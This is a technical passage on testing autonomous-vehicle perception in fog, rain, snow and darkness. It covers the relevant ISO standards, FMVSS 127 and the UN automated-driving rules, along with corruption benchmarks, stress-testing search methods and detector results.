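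Fog affects lidar more because the pulse crosses it twice, which squares the fraction of light that gets through. With a visibility of 50 metres, an object 50 metres away returns 0.25% of the echo it would return in clear air, and one 80 metres away less than 0.01%. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse, which can produce false points in the empty air just in front of the car.

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, several hundred times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens them. Even heavy rain removes less than half of the echo from a car 100 metres away. But radar measures direction and shape only coarsely. It may pick up an echo without showing whether a pedestrian or a signpost caused it, so it can't fully replace the other sensors.

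| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls exponentially | Loss counts twice; false points nearby | Almost no effect |
| Rain | Drops on the glass distort the image; wet roads reflect lights | Weaker echoes; wet surfaces reflect pulses away | Somewhat weaker echoes |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects; lying snow hides lane markings | False points from flakes | Little effect, unless wet snow covers the sensor |
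| Spray | Hides the vehicle ahead in bursts | Can look like a solid object | Small effect |
| Low sun | Overexposed areas; stray light in the lens | More background noise | No effect |
| Darkness | Noisy or blurred images | No effect | No effect |
| Dirt on the sensor | Hides the same part of every frame | Blocks or weakens some beams | Wet dirt weakens echoes |

In darkness, a camera collects too few photons. Their number varies at random, so a pixel that receives a hundredth of the light has about ten times as much noise relative to its signal. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

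Dirt is especially dangerous because it stays in place, so mud on the lens can cause missed detections in more consecutive frames than a tracker can fill in.

### Writing down a test envelope

ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives manufacturers a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain (ODD). The vocabulary has three main branches: scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). The environmental branch covers wind, rain, snow, airborne particles (such as fog, dust and smoke) and illumination. Illumination includes the time of day, the position of the sun, cloud and artificial light.

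An entry in this style might limit the car to rain of up to 5 millimetres per hour, visibility of at least 200 metres, and daylight. A tester can try to reproduce these limits, but the car must also detect whether conditions are within them, which is harder. A car that can't estimate visibility, for example, can't tell whether it is above or below 200 metres.

The standard defines the terms for describing an ODD but doesn't set their values, so a manufacturer can validly describe an ODD that excludes all rain.

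ISO 34502, from 2022, helps testers find the conditions within those limits that could cause problems. It groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty is in perception, the behaviour of other traffic or control of the vehicle. For perception, testers look for disturbances in the sensor and the car that carries it, in the space between the sensor and the object, and in the object itself. For a lidar, these could be a dirty cover, spray from a lorry and a black car that reflects little laser light. Together they could hide the black car, even if each might be harmless alone.

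This approach is a better starting point than a list of weather types because it is based on how each sensor works. It leads testers to include black cars, which are a problem in any weather. But it expects a system to handle only what a competent and careful human driver could, so it has the same weakness in dense fog as requirements based on human vision. Deliberate attacks need separate treatment because an attacker will look for whatever the testers left out.

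### Choosing combinations

Even a short list of conditions produces too many combinations to test on a track. The six features in Hawkins's stop-sign example give 1,728. To reduce the number, software engineers often choose tests so that every pair of levels, such as heavy rain with darkness, occurs at least once. Hawkins's table would need at least 16 tests, because two features with four levels each have 16 pairs of levels, and in practice it would need a few more.

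Testing every pair of conditions can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide. The levels of rain, glare and ambient light in the table form 48 combinations, and a set of 20 tests can include at most 20 of them. Such a set could easily miss a detector failure that occurs only in heavy rain, in the dark, with glare from a particular angle. Covering every combination of three features takes at least 64 tests.

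Testers use situation coverage to track what a set of tests leaves out. They divide the ODD into situations and report the share that at least one test has reached. This share depends on how finely they divide the ODD. If "fog" is a single situation, one run in thin mist counts as full coverage of fog. A single run also gives little evidence of how often the system fails in that situation.

With the partial operational domains used by Shahbeigi and colleagues, good results in sunshine can't offset poor results in rain. Good results in light rain can still offset poor results in heavy rain if both belong to the same domain, so the boundaries between domains should be set where the physics changes. For fog, equal steps in β would make more sense than equal steps in visibility, because the contrast at a given distance depends exponentially on β.

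The sensor table suggests which conditions to test together when the number of tests is limited. Darkness and fog should be tested together because fog weakens both camera and lidar, and darkness weakens the camera further, so the vehicle has to rely mainly on radar. Wet snow at night should also be tested, even if it is rare, because it can impair all the sensors at once. Tests chosen only to cover pairs of conditions would not prioritize such a combination.

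### What the fixed tests prescribe

The most detailed binding test of perception at night is in FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and light trucks. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued it in 2024. As National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h). Its brakes must also engage automatically at up to 90 mph for an imminent collision with a vehicle and up to 45 mph for one with a pedestrian. The pedestrian tests use dummies, and any contact is a failure:

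| Pedestrian | Light | Speed of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | 10–60 km/h |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | Daylight | 10–50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the lane | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | 10–55 km/h |
| Adult walking along the lane | Daylight; dark with low beams; dark with high beams | 10–65 km/h |

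"Daylight" means at least 2,000 lux and "dark" means at most 0.2 lux, a difference of a factor of 10,000. Dusk and most street-lit roads fall between the two. None of the tests in the dark include a child.

Testers run the tests only in good weather, without rain, snow, or any fog or smoke that affects visibility. They also avoid driving towards or away from a low sun (less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's direction). These limits make results repeatable, but they exclude most of the conditions in the sensor table. The standard partly compensates by requiring the car to warn its driver of a malfunction, including one caused only by a blocked sensor.

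Manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small-volume manufacturers have an extra year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* notes that the document is a notice of proposed rulemaking, so the 2029 date still stands. The headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the extension is final, and some of the trade press reported it that way. The proposal would also add a procedure to verify that the system detects a malfunction and alerts the driver.

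CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that NHTSA based its proposed extension partly on tests of 2025 models, which struggled at high speeds and in low light. In its notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify, and therefore sell, their cars. Car makers had already asked a court to overturn the rule. According to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*, they consider it unrealistic to require a car to stop without contact from 62 mph. A safety group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the government is also speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars, which rely on automatic braking too.

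Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, can't ban a car, but its star ratings affect sales. Its pedestrian tests include runs at night, some of them under street lights, which fills part of the gap between 0.2 and 2,000 lux. The 2026 protocols add variations on the standard scenarios to check that a car performs well on more than the published ones. The standard track tests still take place without precipitation and with visibility of more than a kilometre, so a car can score well in them without any evidence of how it performs in fog.

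UN Regulation 157 (2020) applies to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The regulation requires track tests, such as a stationary obstacle in the lane or a car cutting in, and a minimum forward detection range of 46 metres at 60 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h.

A fixed range in metres is a useful requirement because it applies in any weather. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the echo a lidar receives from 46 metres away is only 0.4% as strong as in clear air. The regulation therefore requires a strategy for conditions that shorten the range, such as slowing down, handing control back to the driver or not switching on. The manufacturer describes this strategy and the approval authority assesses it. But the track tests take place in conditions that allow the system to be active,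 so a manufacturer that excludes fog doesn't have to show that the system can avoid an obstacle in it.

China's mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. If the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't take over, the car must be capable of changing lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside, or at least in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. At the UN, China's representative said the national rules were based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

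### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving systems, meaning Level 3 and above. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including those of the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must decide through its own process whether to adopt any of the template.

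Regulation 185 can't take effect before late January 2027. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

Both texts depend much less on fixed tests than FMVSS 127 does. Japan's representative explained in remarks included in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that they rely more on a safety management system (the manufacturer's procedures for handling risk), a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk), and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026)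 reports that the benchmark is again a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and authorities audit whether the scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

The draft global regulation addresses weather and lighting mainly through the operational design domain (ODD). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, lists them among the conditions that a manufacturer must describe. The draft's performance requirements are general, for example that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley notes that none of them are objective and quantitative, so the draft sets no minimum visibility, light level or detection rate that every system has to meet.

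In drafts for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the European Commission proposed that authorities judge coverage by assessing the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario, compliance with traffic rules, and how these depend on each other. According to a footnote, no single item is enough to document coverage. A proposal from the University of Warwick's WMG also refers to links between ODD attributes and between their values. These links matter for perception because a system that may drive at 100 km/h in dry weather might be safe at only 60 km/h in rain.

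The guidance is less definite about how many scenarios to test. Under one proposal on testing the fallback, manufacturers would justify their choice and number of scenarios, but the proposal removes earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. An authority can still ask for statistics, but it will have less guidance to cite if a manufacturer refuses.

### Fixed tests or a safety case

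A fixed test gives every manufacturer the same task, and a collision with the dummy is hard to dispute. For example, NHTSA's results on 2025 models revealed a weakness in low light across current systems. US law also favors fixed tests. Sidley points out that federal safety standards must be specific and objective, and that manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A requirement to be "free from unreasonable risk" would be hard to enforce without an authority that approves vehicles in advance.

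Engineers can tune a system to fixed tests. A car that stops for an adult dummy at 0.2 lux in dry air may not stop for a child in drizzle. More tests would help, but no single list could suit both a motorway system that switches off in rain and a driverless taxi in a city with snowy winters. A safety case can instead address the conditions in each system's operational design domain (ODD). The association of US vehicle administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the draft global regulation partly because it favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

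Without a common limit, one authority might accept a safety case with a miss rate in fog that another would reject. Countries that apply UN regulations recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient decision in one country can put the vehicle on the roads of many. After the texts were adopted, a UK paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific provision for assessing them.

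The two approaches can be combined. An authority could ask the manufacturer for the lowest visibility in which its system may drive, then run a fixed set of pedestrian tests at that visibility. The European Commission's proposed guidance would permit this, because it lets an authority run its own confirmatory tests within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. These tests may be virtual if the simulation is suitable. For automatic emergency braking, which drivers expect to work whenever they drive, a common minimum test in rain would be more useful than a separate argument from each manufacturer.

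### Conditions between the rules

Several dangerous conditions fall outside all the standard track tests described above, most obviously combinations of conditions. FMVSS 127, for example, tests with pedestrians in darkness but never in darkness and rain, when water on the windscreen and reflections from the road make a dark coat even harder to see. The tests also omit intermediate light levels. A system that passes at 2,000 lux and at 0.2 lux will probably cope with dusk, but a camera that changes its settings at a certain light level could perform worse near that level.

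Leaving out sudden changes is harder to justify. The light and weather stay steady during each track run, but a car on the road may drive out of a dark tunnel into low sun or have its windscreen covered in spray from a lorry. At 10 frames per second, a splash that blinds the camera for a second and a half makes it miss 15 frames, one more than it took to cause the crash in the example by Salay and colleagues.

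Under the UN rules, a manufacturer should include conditions that are reasonably foreseeable within the operational design domain (ODD), as spray and tunnels plainly are. The rules don't list either one, so whether they appear in the evidence depends on the manufacturer's analysis and the authority's audit.

### Does leaving a condition out remove the duty to test it?

Even if a manufacturer excludes fog from the ODD of a Level 3 motorway system, the car can still drive into a fog bank at 130 km/h. UN Regulation 157 normally requires the system to give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over before it begins an emergency stop. At constant speed, the car covers 361 metres in that time, and braking to a halt at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres. The car may therefore drive more than half a kilometre in fog that its system was not designed to handle.

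Slowing down at once helps. If the system can see 50 metres ahead, reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within that distance from about 73 km/h, or from about 55 km/h on a slippery road that halves the braking. But the car has to detect the fog before it can slow down for it, and it still has to detect a stopped vehicle while it slows.

If fog is excluded from the operational design domain (ODD), tests still need to check whether the system notices fog, hands over control and stops safely if nobody responds, but they don't need to show that it can drive in fog indefinitely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, treats leaving the ODD as part of the driving task. It requires the system to recognise when the ODD conditions are no longer met and to respond.

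The UN guidance is similar but less detailed. An SAE proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that after leaving the ODD, systems with and without a fallback driver must both aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. According to the same document, the rules specify when a car must reach such a "mitigated risk condition" but not how. Under the guidance, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on. On a foggy motorway, how and where it stops matter greatly because drivers behind may not see it in time.

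SAE has also proposed in-service reporting guidance that counts a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if the risk arises within the declared ODD. Applied narrowly, this could exclude a car that leaves its ODD by entering fog and fails to notice. In September 2026, the UK still listed questions about what happens after an ODD exit among the items for the next phase of work.

Warning the car in advance would make the problem easier. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, describes a use case in which the system is told about bad weather further down the road. A Level 3 car can then hand control back to the driver while visibility is still good. This works only if someone has detected and reported the bad weather, so the car still needs tests in which no warning arrives.

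## Simulated conditions: fixed corruption sets and searches for the worst setting

Dense fog at night with a child in the road is hard to arrange on a test track and almost impossible to repeat exactly. Software can produce it in seconds, so many published figures on perception in bad weather come from simulation. Testers either add artificial weather to real recordings or build the whole scene in a simulator. They can then test a fixed list of conditions or use a program to search for conditions in which the detector fails.

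### How a corrupted test set works

A corruption is an artificial change that imitates weather, bad light or a sensor defect. Testers start with a clear-weather recording in which people have already marked every car and pedestrian. To add fog to a camera image, they fade each pixel's colour towards grey according to its distance, using the exponential law for contrast. To add fog to a lidar scan, they weaken each echo according to its distance, delete the points that would be too faint to register, and add false points near the sensor. They repeat the process at several severities. The objects haven't moved, so the original labels still apply, and any change in the score comes from the corruption alone.

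The format of fixed corruption sets comes from ImageNet-C, a 2019 set of artificially damaged photographs for testing image classifiers. For lidar, *OmniLiDAR* (2026) describes the progression from optical models of fog and snow to Robo3D, a benchmark that also covers sensor failures. KITTI-C, from 2023, covers both cameras and lidar. It applies 27 types of corruption, each at five severities, to KITTI, a public set of annotated driving recordings.

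These methods usually change only the sensor data, so pedestrians in artificial rain carry no umbrellas, the road doesn't reflect headlights, and lorries throw up no spray. Even a low score may therefore overstate real-world performance.

### Averages and lowest scores

In *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 detectors, all trained only on clear data, on KITTI-C's simulated rain, fog and strong sunlight. Their own detector, DiffFusion, uses a generative network to clean up the camera image, then fills in missing lidar points.

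The three detectors that used only a camera scored between 7 and 11 out of 100 for cars even in clear weather, because a single camera judges distance poorly and the test requires an accurate box in three dimensions. In artificial fog, one of them fell from 8.1 to 0.9. The other ten did much better. He and colleagues rank detectors by the average over the three conditions, and the last column here gives the lowest of the three instead:

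| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffFusion | lidar and camera | 85.1 | 72.0 | 60.3 (rain) |
| PV-RCNN | lidar | 84.4 | 70.3 | 51.6 (rain) |
| SECOND | lidar | 81.6 | 68.3 | 52.6 (rain) |
| LoGoNet | lidar and camera | 85.0 | 66.3 | 55.8 (rain) |
| Part-A² | lidar | 82.5 | 63.2 | 41.6 (rain) |
| PointRCNN | lidar | 80.6 | 62.1 | 51.3 (rain) |
| Focals Conv-F | lidar and camera | 85.9 | 55.6 | 41.3 (rain) |
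| PointPillars | lidar | 78.4 | 54.3 | 36.2 (rain) |
| EPNet | lidar and camera | 82.7 | 50.1 | 36.3 (rain) |
| 3DSSD | lidar | 80.0 | 32.8 | 26.1 (sunlight) |

PV-RCNN's average score is four points higher than LoGoNet's, but its lowest score is four points lower. Part-A² has a slightly higher average than PointRCNN, but its score in its worst condition is almost ten points lower. An engineer who chose by the average would pick the wrong detector for rain in both cases. Focals Conv-F has the best score in clear weather but loses more than half of it in rain.

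Each figure in the last column is an average over five severities, so even that column doesn't give a true worst-condition score. PV-RCNN's 51.6 in rain, for example, could come from scores of 75, 63, 52, 40 and 28. A worst-case argument needs the score at the highest severity, which the summary doesn't include.

How much a severity average can hide is clear from an experiment in which Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, deleted a growing share of lidar points at random. BEVFusion is a detector that merges lidar and six cameras into a single view from above, and it can also run on one type of sensor. On lidar alone, its mAP on nuScenes was:

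| Points deleted | 0% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 64.7 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 48.1 | 34.1 |

Removing the first 60% of the points lowered mAP by less than 8 points, and removing the next 30% lowered it by almost 23 more. The average mAP over the five damaged levels is 51.3, which does not show the steep fall at the end. In one recording with 90% of the points missing, the detector did not find an object until five samples later, when the object had come closer. At two samples per second, that is 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 40 km/h travels 28 metres.

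However, randomly deleting points simulates fog only crudely. It thins out near and far objects equally, while real fog removes distant objects first and adds false points close to the car. A 90% deletion rate therefore doesn't correspond to any particular visibility.

Some studies merge the conditions before scoring. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, used rain, snow, two kinds of noise and two changes in point density, all at severity 4 of 5. Their modified PointRCNN gained 3.3 points on corrupted data, but one score for the mixture can't show whether the detector improved in noise and got worse in snow. Pooling conditions also causes problems with real images. Taylor (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tried to keep misses below 20% and found that a single confidence threshold for all weather failed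 in fog. Separate thresholds met this target but produced up to 117 false alarms per image in some conditions.

### When fog reaches both sensors

Engineers combine sensors hoping that one will work when the other fails. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this. With a clean camera, BEVFusion had an mAP of 50.1 after losing 90% of its lidar points, compared with 34.1 on lidar alone. With blurred cameras and clean lidar, its mAP fell from 68.5 to 65.7. But the researchers corrupted data from only one sensor at a time, and fog and snow affect both.

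Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, tested the combination. They applied the heaviest of three severities to the lidar, to the cameras, and then to both. BEVFusion, which again scored 68.5 on clean data, had these results:

| Heavy corruption | Lidar only affected | Cameras only affected | Both affected |
|---|---|---|---|
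| Fog | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.9 |
| Snow | 64.8 | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| Motion blur | 57.6 | 64.2 | 50.8 |

In fog, corrupting the lidar data alone lowers the detector's score by 5.2 points and corrupting the camera data alone lowers it by 2.6, a total of 7.8. Corrupting both lowers it by 9.6. The joint loss is also larger than the sum for snow and for motion blur. However, FUTR3D, another detector in the same study, lost slightly less in fog than the sum of its separate losses, so tests of each sensor alone are not enough to work out the joint result.

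FUTR3D is another example of an average hiding a worse result in one condition. Ding and colleagues summarise robustness with a "resilience rate", the average share of its clean score that a detector keeps. FUTR3D's rate with both sensors affected is 63%, but it kept only 48% of its clean score in snow.

Adding a camera can even make detection worse. In KITTI-C's fog, Focals Conv-F and EPNet scored about 44, while PointPillars, an older detector that uses only lidar, scored 64. He et al. attribute this to poor image data degrading the combined result. Training only on clear recordings doesn't teach a detector when to ignore its camera.

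The fog results for Focals Conv-F and BEVFusion can't be meaningfully compared, because the two tests used different recordings, methods of simulating fog and scoring rules. Focals Conv-F lost almost half its score in fog, while BEVFusion lost only 14% in fog labelled "heavy". *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats published robustness scores only as context for this reason, and bases its claims on detectors that its own researchers ran under the same conditions.

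### An even grid of weather settings

A full simulator gives testers control over the scene as well as the sensor data. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, which derives its requirement from stopping distance, used the open driving simulator CARLA. A car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h, and five off-the-shelf camera detectors must reach an average confidence of 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres away. The researchers gave cloud, rain, fog, and the height and direction of the sun three levels each, and combined them with four degrees of obstruction of the sign:

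3⁵ × 4 = 972 settings

Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun degraded performance the most. A second set of 1,056 runs used finer steps, more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction.

The individual cases are more revealing than the overall trend:

| Weather | Obstruction | Where the confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | none | well before 25.55 m |
| Clear | parked ambulance | about 13.5 m |
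| Heavy rain by day | parked ambulance | 11–12 m |
| Rain, fog and cloud at night | parked ambulance | 11–12 m |

The parked ambulance alone caused most of the detection delay in the rainy case, which the study presents as a combined effect of rain and obstruction. Rain delayed detection by only about another two metres. Without the clear-weather run for comparison, a tester could easily blame the whole delay on the weather.

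Combined conditions also made the detection confidence unstable. On a rainy night with the ambulance present, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. In extreme rain with fog, a low sun and a tree in front of the sign, it passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres, then dropped and became stable only at about 8 metres. Recording only the first successful detection would not have revealed these drops.

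The number of runs in an even grid grows quickly as levels are added. Ten levels for each weather setting instead of three would require 400,000 runs. With three levels, the grid has no fog setting between 33% and 67%, so the test would miss a failure that occurs only at 50%.

### Searching for a failure

A search program uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. In adaptive stress testing, it looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied this to a lidar perception system in simulated rain. They used 123 recordings from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long and made in clear weather. A run proceeds as follows:

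1. The program takes the next lidar scan from the recording.
2. It chooses a random seed, a number that determines how the simulated rain affects this scan. In one set of tests the rain falls at 20, 30 or 40 millimetres per hour, and in another at 5, 10 or 15.
3. A physics-based rain model removes some points, shifts others and adds echoes from raindrops. It also calculates how probable that particular pattern is.
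4. The detector, the tracker and a program that predicts the vehicles' paths process the altered scan.
5. The program checks for a failure. It counts a tracking failure if the system loses a vehicle or misplaces it by more than 2 metres, and a prediction failure if even the best of the five likeliest predicted paths ends more than 15 metres from the truth. It ignores failures that also occur without rain.
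6. If there is no failure, it moves on to the next scan.

After each run, the program receives a score. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the rain patterns it chose, and subtracts a large penalty if the recording ended without a failure. Since

log p₁ + log p₂ + … = log (p₁ × p₂ × …)

the highest score goes to the most probable sequence that causes a failure. This steers the search towards ordinary rain and away from freak patterns that would defeat any sensor. A method called Monte Carlo tree search then returns to the most promising beginnings and tries new continuations, up to 2,000 times per recording.

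In the heavier rain, the search found a failure in 51% of the recordings, compared with 25% for random choices with the same number of attempts. In the lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. All of these were tracking failures, because the tracker lost vehicles before the predictions could go wrong. When Delecki and colleagues counted only prediction failures, the search found them in 29% of the recordings in the lighter rain. In one recording, a car in the next lane was accelerating straight ahead, but the rain made it appear to turn into the test car's path, which might have made a real car brake hard for no reason.

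A preliminary experiment without the rain model shows why searching over sequences is useful. The program could delete points from one chosen vehicle. It found that removing 15 points from a single scan reversed the vehicle's apparent direction, which led the system to predict that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. A competing method, which attacks each scan separately by deleting the points the detector relies on most, removed 112 points and caused the detector to miss the vehicle.

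The failures are limited as safety evidence. A position error of 2 metres may be harmless if the vehicle is far away, and Delecki and colleagues did not connect the perception system to a car that could brake. The search identifies the most probable failure but doesn't estimate how often failures occur. The rain model generates a new pattern for each scan, so it doesn't reproduce a drop of water that stays on the lidar's cover and blocks the same beams for several seconds.

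### A failure found, and failures left

A successful search shows that a failure exists in the simulation and gives the engineer a sequence of scans to replay and study. If the failure also occurs with real sensors in similar weather, it proves that the system is unsafe in that situation, even if its average performance is good.

Finding no failure proves much less than finding one. The guided search found failures in twice as many recordings as the random one, so at least a quarter of the recordings had a failure that 2,000 random attempts missed. The competing method, which deletes the most important points, found tracking failures in 69% of the recordings. Its disturbances were much less like rain, but the result shows that the guided search had not found every way the system could fail.

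A search can also miss a failure because of the measure that guides it. *Bayesian optimisation*, another common method, uses a statistical model to estimate the outcomes of untried settings and choose the next test. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) used it to test a driving function without a perception system, searching for runs in which the car moved far to the side. The search easily found runs in which the car left the road, but needed many more simulations to find a smaller group in which a numerical solver failed. In a perception test, a search for the largest position error might similarly miss cases where the system fails to detect a pedestrian at all.

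Small regions of failure are easy to miss in any case. Suppose a detector fails only when each of five weather settings lies within a particular tenth of its range. This region makes up

0.1⁵ = 1/100,000

of all possible settings, and 10,000 random runs would miss it completely about 90% of the time. A guided search does better if the scores get gradually worse near the region. If the failure appears abruptly, the search has nothing to follow.

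### Simulating the errors instead of the sensors

Processing artificial images or lidar scans is slow, and Delecki and colleagues' search took about 90 minutes per recording. A *perception error model* avoids this by leaving out the sensor data. The simulator supplies the position of every object, and the model randomly marks each one as detected or missed, with probabilities learned from the real detector's errors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* used this approach in its simulation, in which the longest gap in detection mattered most.

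Such a model makes it possible to study very rare crashes. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) built one for a camera detector from 37,498 labelled objects in KITTI. The model takes 14 numbers that describe an object's type, position and orientation, and how much of it is hidden, and returns the probability that the detector will find it. It is only moderately accurate. Given one object that the detector found and one that it missed, it assigns the higher probability to the first about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

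They then simulated two cars driving 15 metres apart at 70 km/h. The front car stops abruptly, and the car behind brakes only when its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash. None of the 10,000 ordinary runs ended in a crash, because that required the detector to miss the obstacle many times in a row.

*Importance sampling* solves this by making misses more common and then correcting for it. Suppose a crash requires three misses in a row, each with a probability of 1%, so that the true probability is one in a million. If the tester raises the probability of a miss to 50%, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each of these crashes then counts only as

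(0.01 / 0.5)³ = 0.000008

and one eighth of that is again one in a million. The tester gets the right answer from a few hundred runs instead of many millions.

The method works badly if the tester makes the wrong misses more common. When Innes and Ramamoorthy raised the miss rate to 50% at every distance, 77 of 100 runs crashed, but the runs contained so many unnecessary misses that they were extremely improbable, and the estimated crash probability was about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Their adaptive version starts from realistic miss rates and runs simulations in batches of 100. After each batch, it selects the runs that came closest to a crash and adjusts the miss rates to match them. After ten batches, it left detection almost unchanged at safe distances and reduced it only where a miss matters. Of the final 100 runs, 52 crashed, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error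 of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

At that rate, a tester would need about 200 trillion ordinary runs to see one crash, so nobody can check the number directly. The sampling method is sound, but the estimate can be wrong because the error model handles each frame separately, based only on the position and appearance of the car ahead. If glare hid the car throughout one approach in a million, the crash probability would be at least 200 million times higher.

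Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road, and can't produce phantom objects. Adding fog would require a record of the detector's errors in real fog at known visibilities. A perception error model makes simulation much faster, but it still needs data from bad weather.

### Weather from video generators

Developers can also generate a whole scene, weather included, instead of altering a recording. A *world model* is a neural network that learns from large amounts of video how scenes look and change, then generates new ones. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a simulator supplies the lane lines and a box for every road user, and a text prompt sets the weather and lighting. The network generates the next camera frames, the driving software reacts to them, and the simulator updates the scene. With one camera, the system produces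 68 frames per second on a single high-end processor, fast enough for real-time driving.

NVIDIA trained the network on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. Some weather conditions were rare in these recordings, so the developers gave them extra weight in training. They also set aside 5,000 clips for evaluation, balanced across categories that include rain, snow, fog and night.

Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, has announced a similar model that generates lidar data as well as camera images. It builds on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model Genie 3. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the Waymo model's scenes include tornadoes and flooded streets, which a test fleet might not encounter for years.

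These systems can show a driving program conditions that no corruption recipe contains, such as standing water that hides the lane markings. They are much less suited to finding the point at which a detector fails, because a prompt for "dense fog" doesn't specify a visibility in metres, so testers can't raise the density in known steps. NVIDIA's training captions came from another AI model that described the weather in words.

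The labels may also not match the images, because the simulator's box marks where a pedestrian should be, but the network generates the pedestrian's image. If the pedestrian is too faint or missing, the test counts a miss against the detector that it couldn't have avoided. The more dangerous mistake is to make the pedestrian too clear for such thick fog, because the detector then passes a test that it would fail on the road. Testers need to compare generated fog with measured fog before they can rely on a pass.

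### Does simulated fog predict results in real fog?

Very few studies make this comparison quantitatively. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* includes a small test with a real car, which showed the expected deterioration but was only qualitative.

He and colleagues provide more. They took detectors trained on clear KITTI recordings and ran them, without further training, on 442 samples of real fog from DENSE, a data set recorded in northern Europe. Visibility in its fog ranged from 20 to 100 metres. The scores for cars can be set beside those in KITTI-C's artificial fog:

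| Detector | Simulated fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 79.5 | 13.8 |
| SECOND | 74.1 | 30.5 |
| DiffFusion | 73.4 | 31.9 |
| PointRCNN | 72.1 | 28.6 |
| Part-A² | 71.6 | 21.3 |
| PointPillars | 64.3 | 23.9 |
| Focals Conv-F | 44.6 | 4.3 |

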